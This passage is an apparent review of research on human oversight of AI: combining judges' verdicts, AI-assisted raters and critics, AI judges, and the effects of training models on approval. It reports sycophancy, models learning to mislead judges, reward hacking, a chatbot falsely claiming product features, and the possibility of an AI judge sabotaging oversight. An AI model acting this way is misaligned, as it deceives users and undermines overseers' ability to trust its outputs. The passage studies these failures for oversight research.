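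The researchers taught ten people to calculate partial return, ten to calculate regret, and ten neither. After either lesson, people's verdicts fit the intended rule significantly better. The algorithm more often learned to drive nearly as well as possible when its verdicts came from people taught regret rather than from untaught people. It did worse with people taught partial return than with untaught people, even though their verdicts matched its assumption more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to limits on what partial-return verdicts can reveal. In their lottery example, comparing outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, but showing that buying the ticket was a mistake requires comparing decisions.

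When people moved to a different game after their lesson, only the partial-return lesson still changed how well their verdicts fitted the rule. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. They also tested changing only the question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which path people preferred, produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" produced no significant shift towards regret. With only nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

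Training of this kind makes verdicts easier to interpret without making judges better at telling good from bad. The researchers had taught everyone the true value of coins, moves and destinations, so the judges had few facts to get wrong. In real oversight, a judge who believes that a broken program works will pass on the error under either rule. The training may also remove useful information. Untaught participants tended to judge by regret, which accounts for where the vehicle is heading. A judge who has learned to count only the points in the clip would stop reporting that the vehicle is going the wrong way.

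### Combining verdicts by vote

If individual judges remain unreliable, a developer can ask several and take the majority view. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the 18th century when this helps. Suppose three judges each have a probability *p* of being right and make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

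When *p* is 0.6, this comes to 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. Subtracting *p* from the formula gives the benefit of asking three judges instead of one, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). The last factor is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so a vote improves judges who are better than chance and harms those who are worse. For any odd number of judges *n*, the majority is right with probability

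Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. As *n* grows, the result approaches 100% if *p* is above one half and zero if it is below. This is Condorcet's jury theorem.

The theorem assumes that judges make independent errors, but judges who read the same material seldom do. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on half the questions, which are easy, and only 30% of the time on the other half, which are misleading. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. The last column of the table shows how often the majority is right in this case.

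| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Half the questions easy, half misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 59% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% | 56% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% |

When a large panel votes, a correct answer becomes nearly certain on the easy questions, where each judge has a 90% chance of being right, but a wrong answer becomes nearly certain on the misleading ones, where each judge has a 70% chance of being wrong. A developer who knew only that the judges averaged 60% accuracy would expect the panel to be almost always right, when it would be wrong half the time.

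Differences in ability also limit how much a vote can help. If one judge is right 80% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 74% of the time, so the developer would do better to rely on the first judge alone. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs and magnetic resonance imaging* notes similar results in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, where combining the diagnoses of doctors of very different ability did worse than relying on the best doctor.

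Results from AI debates are consistent with this. Khan and colleagues' judges were usually right, and combining their verdicts helped. In the 2026 experiment on mistaken beliefs, most people were wrong before a debate, and so were most majority verdicts from groups of three. After the debate, most of the majority verdicts were right.

### When does confidence help?

A simple vote gives a guess the same weight as a near certainty. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied pairs of people who could tell each other how sure they were. Each person saw two brief displays, each with six striped patches, and chose the display in which one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. If the two people disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

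Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member. The results fitted a model in which people share only their confidence. In this model, a person's confidence is the strength of the visual signal multiplied by that person's sensitivity *s*, plus some random noise. Combining two people's confidence adds their sensitivities, but it multiplies the noise by only √2 because independent noise partly cancels out. So

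sensitivity of the pair = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

Two equally sensitive people together are about 1.41 times as sensitive as either alone. If one is half as sensitive as the other, the pair is 6% more sensitive than its better member, but if one is only a fifth as sensitive, the pair is 15% less sensitive. The break-even ratio is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Below that ratio, the less able person's confident mistakes hurt the pair more than that person's successes help it.

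The researchers checked this by secretly adding noise to one person's display. Pairs with unequal displays no longer beat their better member, and most pairs whose ratio was below 0.4 did worse than that member alone. In two further experiments, pairs who could talk gained even though they never learned the right answer, while pairs who could only see each other's choices gained nothing, even when they learned the answer after every trial. This is encouraging for oversight, where judges rarely get feedback, but each experiment had only 11 to 15 pairs and used a simple visual task.

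*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) found that combining people's judgments can improve accuracy even if they never talk to each other. People did a similar visual task alone, and Koriat then paired them and took the more confident answer from each pair. Those answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Taking the most confident answer from groups of three raised accuracy to 71.9%.

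He then used pairs of lines and shapes chosen so that most people would misjudge some of them. On items that most people got right, the more confident answer was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the better member. On items that most people got wrong, the more confident answer was right 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member and 31.9% for the less confident answer.

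Koriat explains this by how people become confident. Someone choosing between two answers recalls various clues and grows surer the more consistently they point to one answer. Most people draw on the same clues, so confidence follows the popular answer whether or not it is right. For example, a person who names Sydney as the capital of Australia has heard of the city many times and may well be surer than one who correctly chooses Canberra. People do not seem to notice when confidence is misleading. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes pairs who kept relying on it even in such cases.

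Words are a poor way to convey confidence. In 1961, US military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance" of success. They meant about 30%, but Kennedy reportedly thought they meant higher odds. Mellers and colleagues use this example in their 2019 review to argue for stating confidence in numbers. Superforecasters' predictions became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 10%, which suggests that even small differences in their stated confidence carried information.

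If judges give numbers, a developer can also combine their partial evidence. When several judges each reach 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than 70%. The Good Judgment Project's best formula averaged forecasts on a scale based on odds, then made the result more or less extreme by an amount estimated from data. For example, squaring the odds would turn a shared forecast of 70%, or 7 to 3, into 49 to 9, or 84%. The formula also gave more weight to people with a good record, and it beat a simple average by as much as 60%. But if the judges all reached 70% because of the same misleading sentence in a transcript, the adjustment would make the combined forecast more confident in the wrong answer.

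### What discussion adds

Mercier and Claidière, in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, explain how discussion can both weaken and improve a group's judgment. Votes and averages work because people's errors differ, and discussion tends to make people more alike. But discussion in small groups often makes individual answers more accurate.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, combined the benefits of discussion and averaging. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people for numerical estimates, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, and the average of all their answers had 52% less error than individual estimates did. Groups of five then discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. The average of 280 groups' answers was about 49% more accurate than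 the average of the whole crowd's first answers, and even the average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the crowd's. People influenced others in their own group but not in other groups, so much of the groups' error could still cancel out in the average.

According to Delaware Public Media, the groups more often reported sharing arguments and reasoning together than following their most confident member. ScienceAlert describes later research in which groups did better by breaking a problem into parts. For example, a group might estimate the height of one storey and then how many storeys would fit in the tower.

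These experiments used general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, which may favour discussion. One person who guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 5,000 metres tall can badly distort an average, and a group can talk that person out of it. When judges choose between two answers, each mistaken judge adds only one wrong vote. Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy in the 2026 debate experiment, where judges chose between two statements. The judges in each group had also read the same debate, so they had less to tell one another than forecasters who had each followed different news.

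### Choosing a method

Voting is a good way to combine judges who have similar ability and are right more often than not on the kind of question being asked. It works better if the judges don't all see the same evidence, for example if each reads a different debate on the same question. This requires more AI-written text, which is cheap to generate, but no more human time.

Discussion is worthwhile when judges know different things, or when someone who spots a mistake can show it to the others. For example, one judge might notice that a program never closes a file, and the others could check the code in seconds. Developers should still record each judge's verdict before the discussion starts, and use several separate small groups instead of one large meeting. With 15 judges, five groups of three would produce five fairly independent verdicts. Discussion may also help when two judges differ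 in ability. *Does interaction matter?* found that automatically taking the more confident answer worked far worse for such pairs than letting them talk.

A judge's confidence should count only where developers have shown that it correlates with accuracy for that kind of material, and preferably for that judge. UK AISI asks whether developers should discount individual verdicts that a judge is unsure of, or discount judges who are badly calibrated overall. In AI debates, confidence correlated with accuracy on questions about science and technology but not on the restyled detective stories.

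The test questions need to include some that most people get wrong, because voting, selection by agreement and weighting by confidence all appear to work well without them. Even then, the test may become outdated. An AI system trained on a panel's verdicts is rewarded most for arguments that persuade the majority and make it confident, so training can turn questions the panel used to answer correctly into ones that most members confidently get wrong, as many people do with the capital of Australia.

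## Can AI assist the human judge, or take the judge's place?

Selecting and combining judges makes better use of what people can already do. A developer can also give each judge an AI assistant, which might point out possible flaws in an answer or find relevant web pages. In a December 2024 post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind called this "rater assistance". They used "hybridization" to mean combining verdicts that people and AI reach separately, for example by sending a case to a person only when the AI is unsure.

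### Written critiques

Researchers at OpenAI ran the best-known early experiments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Paid raters listed as many flaws in a summary as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Raters given the critiques listed about 50% more flaws.

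Assisted raters could also have produced longer lists by accepting every critique. To check for this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Raters found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote the summaries considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters', so the longer lists contained more real flaws. The critiques may have helped partly by saving raters effort, because the researchers had told them to read only as much of the original text as they needed.

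*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied the review of computer code. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them, so the researchers knew the right answer. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

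CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more invented ones. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more thorough reviews than programmers working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so the programmers helped mainly by removing invented bugs.

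The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, second raters working without critiques lowered the ratings of 6% of "flawless" answers by as much. The comparison overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

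McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on assisted verdicts produces a better model. They warned that AI critics might remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. For example, if a critic wrongly flags a safe but unusual way of opening files, every rater who trusts the critic will mark down the same programs.

Newer research aims to catch the invented flaws before they mislead anyone. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes an AI checker for review comments, tested on projects at the software company Atlassian. Its precision and recall were both 0.85, so about 85% of the comments it flagged were invented, and it missed about 15% of the invented ones. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) provides test cases for such checkers, including true comments made false by negating them or attaching them to the wrong piece of code.

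### Evidence without a verdict

Bridgers (2024) described checking raters' accuracy separately for cases where the assistant is right and cases where it is wrong. She gave this talk, *Scalable Oversight*, before her team had results to share. The full results appeared in *Human-AI Complementarity*, the study mentioned earlier in which people judged the cases the AI was least sure of.

Raters in these experiments decided whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters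 working alone were right 75.1% of the time.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3%. The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. The table compares the main versions of this assistance to no assistance.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
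|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No clear change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
| Verdict only | Accuracy rose | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | Accuracy rose to 86% | Accuracy fell |
| Two full reports with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

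Only the search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy overall, plausibly because a rater can read a quotation and reach a different conclusion from the AI's, whereas a finished argument leads to the AI's conclusion even when it is wrong. Raters did not over-rely on the two opposing reports, but they may have ignored them. The reports are also a weak test of debate because neither side replied to the other.

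Overall accuracy was 89.3% when the AI's verdict settled the cases it was confident about and an unassisted majority vote settled the other 280. Giving those raters the quotations raised it to the 91.3% reported earlier. People judged only 15% of the sentences, so even flawless raters would have raised overall accuracy to no more than about 93.5%.

Practice may explain part of the gain from quotations, since raters from earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, individual raters working alone were right 82.7% of the time. Combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts raised accuracy to 90.3%. Quotations no longer helped these more practised raters, and showing them the AI's full report with its confidence made them less accurate. The researchers had chosen the 62% cut-off because it worked well on the same sentences, though a range of other cut-offs also beat the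 AI alone.

### When does routing pay?

Suppose people are right and the AI wrong on a share *P* of cases, and the reverse on a share *R*. A routing rule picks the human answer in a fraction *u* of the cases where only people are right, and in a fraction *v* of those where only the AI is right. Compared with using the AI alone,

change in accuracy = *uP* − *vR*

The experiments by Shi and colleagues covered 3,957 safety-related items. Only people were right on 12.7% of them (*P*), and only the AI was right on 15.5% (*R*). A perfect rule for choosing between the two would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. A rule that picked people at random would have lowered accuracy, because it would have picked them equally often in both cases (*u* = *v*) and *R* is larger than *P*. To do better than the AI alone, a rule had to pick people more than 1.2 times as often when only they were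 right as when only the AI was.

The requirement becomes stricter as the AI's lead in accuracy grows. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was right on 68.9% of items and people on 49.9%. Only people were right on 8.9%, which means only the AI was right on about 28%, so the same ratio had to exceed 3. The AI's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones well enough to meet that requirement, and on questions about detecting deception it did not distinguish them at all.

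Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

Assistance can also remove the differences that routing depends on. In one version, raters saw three possible answers from the AI, in random order and with reasons. Panels of three raters corrected 36.7% of the AI's mistakes without this help and 20.6% with it. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters seldom chose the right one. On questions about lying, they chose it in 11% of the cases where they picked from the list. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the types of help, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

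Splitting a task between people and AI can fail if the AI divides it badly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI divided hard questions into smaller ones and gave people those it was least sure of. This helped on questions about long texts but not on detecting deception. For example, the AI wrote questions about the gardening advice in one conversation, but none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

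### Why people and AI often do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from the 106 experiments mentioned earlier. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, where *g* is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages), but they did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).

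The average hides the contrast described earlier: a gain over both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and a loss relative to the AI alone when they were worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
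| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to know when to trust the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong about one. A better AI may also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

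Recchia and colleagues point out that the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) again found a loss in a newer review, *AutoAnalysis*. They had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 results that included the AI's performance alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted data may be wrong. However, the two reviews used almost entirely different studies and reached similar conclusions.

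Results also depended on the kind of task. In the 2024 review, human-AI combinations showed losses on decisions (*g* = −0.27) and a gain on creating content that was not significantly different from zero (*g* = 0.19). Judging AI output is a decision, so oversight belongs to the less promising group. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The 2026 review found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though it cannot show that the division caused the improvement. In code review, for instance, an AI could run the tests while a person decides whether the program does what the customer asked for.

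### When the judge is an AI

Developers already train models on the verdicts of AI judges, especially for tasks that a computer can't check automatically, such as creative writing. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges using about 5 million calls to AI models, far more than would be possible with human judges. When the researchers assigned the adviser's answer, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, which uses a single adviser, on every task. When the adviser chose its own answer, it convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training the adviser on those verdicts would have reinforced its mistakes. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. The researchers suspected that their judges had been trained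 to answer questions rather than weigh debates, and they called for comparisons with human judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies a condition for debate to help when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

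Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when the judge saw only the answer. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic could add little.

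The judges also differed in how they responded to the critic. In the successful pairs, they nearly always worked through the problem themselves. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, the judge in one of the unsuccessful pairs did so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, where it tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a better critic from that of a judge that checked, because it had only five pairs and the two always occurred together.

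The critic's opening statement produced almost all the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. For these tasks, a developer could save money by using one independent critique instead of a full debate. But a computer could check every answer in the experiment, and Elasky and colleagues did not test whether the result holds for research proposals or other work without a clear right answer.

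### Do experiments with people still matter?

The case for studying human judges is weak for programs with thorough tests and for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, where neither a person nor an AI needs to give a verdict. It is stronger elsewhere, even if AI judges are cheaper and often more accurate, partly because AI models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two leading models, but only 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. Always choosing the better verdict from a model and a human panel would have given an accuracy of 78% to 79%, compared with 75% for the two models. Nobody has yet found a rule for choosing that achieves much of this gain, and the errors of other pairs of models might be less correlated.

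*Human-AI Complementarity* gives two further reasons to keep people involved. An AI judge might sabotage the oversight process, and people are by definition the authority on what they want. A commenter on the post by Bridgers and colleagues disputes the second reason, because people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their earlier answers on reflection. The commenter is right that people can be the authority on a question and still answer it unreliably. But experiments can show which ways of asking produce answers that people stand by, so this unreliability is a reason to run more experiments with people.

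#### What an AI judge inherits

Replacing human judges with an AI trained to predict their verdicts does not remove their errors. Suppose 70% of people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. An AI judge that always gives the most likely human verdict will choose the wrong answer every time, and its verdicts will not show that 30% of people preferred the right one.

Measuring how often an AI judge agrees with people won't show whether it has copied their mistakes. In the fact-checking experiments, individual raters recruited online were right 75.1% of the time, so a flawless AI judge would have agreed with them on only 75.1% of verdicts, while one that copied all their mistakes would have agreed on 100%. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that strong AI judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but also favour longer answers, answers in certain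 positions and their own writing. The preference for longer answers could come from human verdicts, but the preference for their own writing probably has another source, so AI judges can have biases of their own as well as inherited ones.

#### AI stand-ins for human participants

Researchers also use AI models as stand-ins to predict how people would respond to an oversight protocol. Unlike a model that replaces the human judge, a stand-in should make the same mistakes people make, so a very accurate model can be a poor stand-in. In the 2026 debate experiment on mistaken beliefs, reading a debate helped people but did not consistently help AI judges. In the study of COVID-19 claims, AI judges with personas based on the participants were more accurate than the participants.

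Researchers can check whether an AI can stand in for human judges by giving both the same questions under the same protocols, then comparing how much each protocol changes their accuracy and which questions they get wrong. Suppose debate raises people's accuracy from 60% to 70% but a model's only from 95% to 96%. An experiment with the model alone would miss most of the benefit to people, because the model already knew nearly all the answers. Researchers could still use AI to narrow 50 versions of a protocol to three, then test those on people, if the AI and people rank a sample of the versions similarly. They would need to repeat the check with each new model, because it may know answers that its predecessor and the participants did not.

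## What happens when a model is trained to win human approval?

In most experiments on oversight, judges see outputs from models that were not trained to win their approval. Training a model on the judges' verdicts changes its outputs, so a judge's error rate on the old outputs may poorly predict the error rate on the new ones.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The judge accepts 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69% of all answers, and 91% of the accepted answers are right. Now suppose that training only makes wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 60% of them. Approval rises 12 points, to 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 81%, which would look like an improvement to a developer who tracked only approval. But accuracy is still 70%, and the share of accepted answers that are right has fallen to 78%.

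The judge may be just as careful as before. The original 20% is an average over the mistakes the model made before training. If the judge always misses certain kinds of mistakes, which made up a fifth of that total, and always notices the rest, a model that learns to make only the kinds the judge misses will get every wrong answer past the same judge.

### How training changes the mix of answers

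Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with a standard idealised description of RLHF. In this description, training reweights the answers that the model could already give:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*)

Here *r* is the answer's score and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. If *r* is the chance that the judge in the example approves, right answers score 0.9. The model's wrong answers are either obvious mistakes, which score 0, or convincing ones, which score 1.

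| β | Right | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 70% | 24% | 6% | 69% |
| 4 | 88% | 1% | 11% | 90% |
| 20 | 61% | 0% | 39% | 94% |
| 30 | 37% | 0% | 63% | 96% |

Mild training helps, because it mostly removes mistakes that the judge can see. Under stronger training, the model stops giving right answers that the judge sometimes rejects and instead gives wrong answers that the judge always accepts. Approval rises throughout, so the developer cannot use it to tell when to stop. Real training does not follow this pattern exactly, because developers usually limit how far a model can move from its starting point, and a model may have no convincing wrong answer to many questions.

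### Do human comparisons reward agreement?

The best-documented example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what users believe at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when a user questioned a correct answer.

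To find out whether human feedback was partly responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset using 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. They then calculated how well each feature predicted which answer people preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

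In a separate test, crowd-workers compared two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. Five people without internet access judged each pair of replies, and the test covered 266 misconceptions. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human verdicts, chose the sycophantic reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The crowd-workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so their errors probably came more from not knowing the facts than from enjoying flattery.

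Sharma and colleagues also tracked sycophancy during training, with mixed results. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic beforehand. When the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts, two of the three forms they measured decreased.

Newer evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is weak and depends on how developers collect their judgments. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, note that agreeing with a user is often correct. They had an AI grader assess both the user's claim and the replies in three datasets. In the Anthropic dataset, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where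 users vote on replies to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, because that person may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. An experimenter could test the conjecture by asking both the person who wrote each prompt and a stranger to judge the same two replies.

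Training can turn a weak preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Leaving out ties, the Anthropic figures give odds of about 1.43 to 1 in favour of the more agreeable reply. Suppose a model starts equally likely to agree with a user or correct them, and nothing else affects the score. In the idealised description, setting β to 5 raises the 1.43-to-1 odds to the fifth power, giving 5.9 to 1, so the model agrees about 85% of the time.

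In practice, the effect on sycophancy varies by question. Shapira and colleagues took questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring of many drafts made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. An average across all questions can therefore hide a large group on which training makes the model more sycophantic.

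### Do the remaining mistakes become harder to catch?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that a model gave before and after training. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, which they could consult. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Each comparison used 250 questions, and judges did not know which version of the model they were assessing.

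The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from human verdicts on similar questions and arguments, and once with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest available tests. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

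| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three experiments. If we assume it did not change at all, we can use the table to estimate roughly how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Accepting one more answer always raises approval, but it raises the judges' error rate if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is right. In the programming experiment, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the first question-answering experiment, judges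 accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer right ones.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of the flawed rewards. Those models became more accurate, and judges accepted their wrong answers far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

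Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that major bugs may account for much of the evidence by making the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They do not question the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier post about the critique, Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

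The programming experiment trained models on only the two easiest tests, which a developer with a full set would have no reason to do. Regardless of any bug, the increases in the table are therefore not a good estimate of what commercial training does, though the result may still apply to work for which only superficial checks exist. The models were also small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters.

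### Asking again once people know the outcome

Judges may give better feedback if they know what happened after someone followed the AI's advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a shopping chatbot. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. If the chatbot falsely says that a cheaper television has 8K, the customer may leave the conversation satisfied and discover the truth only after buying it.

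The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation. For the other, they simulated the customer's purchase and its result before asking for a rating. An AI model supplied the ratings in both cases. The simulation does not depend on the chatbot's description of the product, so the chatbot cannot improve its rating by giving the customer false expectations. But a simulator that is consistently wrong about which products satisfy people would still train the chatbot to recommend the wrong ones.

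Two hundred people then used one version or the other in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service before and after learning whether anything they bought met their requirement. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
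|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, even though one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a customer's first rating and the actual benefit for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but they did for the other chatbot. The usefulness of immediate satisfaction as a measure therefore depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

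Shopping suits this method because the outcome is quick and easy to recognise. A customer can see whether a television has 8K resolution, but a flaw in a safety assessment might not show up for years. A simulation would then have to predict exactly what the judge is unsure about.

### Training a critic alongside the model

Using debate during training is another way to correct the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on difficult mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each answer was correct. The judge never saw the answer key and did not change during training.

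In the baseline, the judge read only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic and wrote a short critique for the judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

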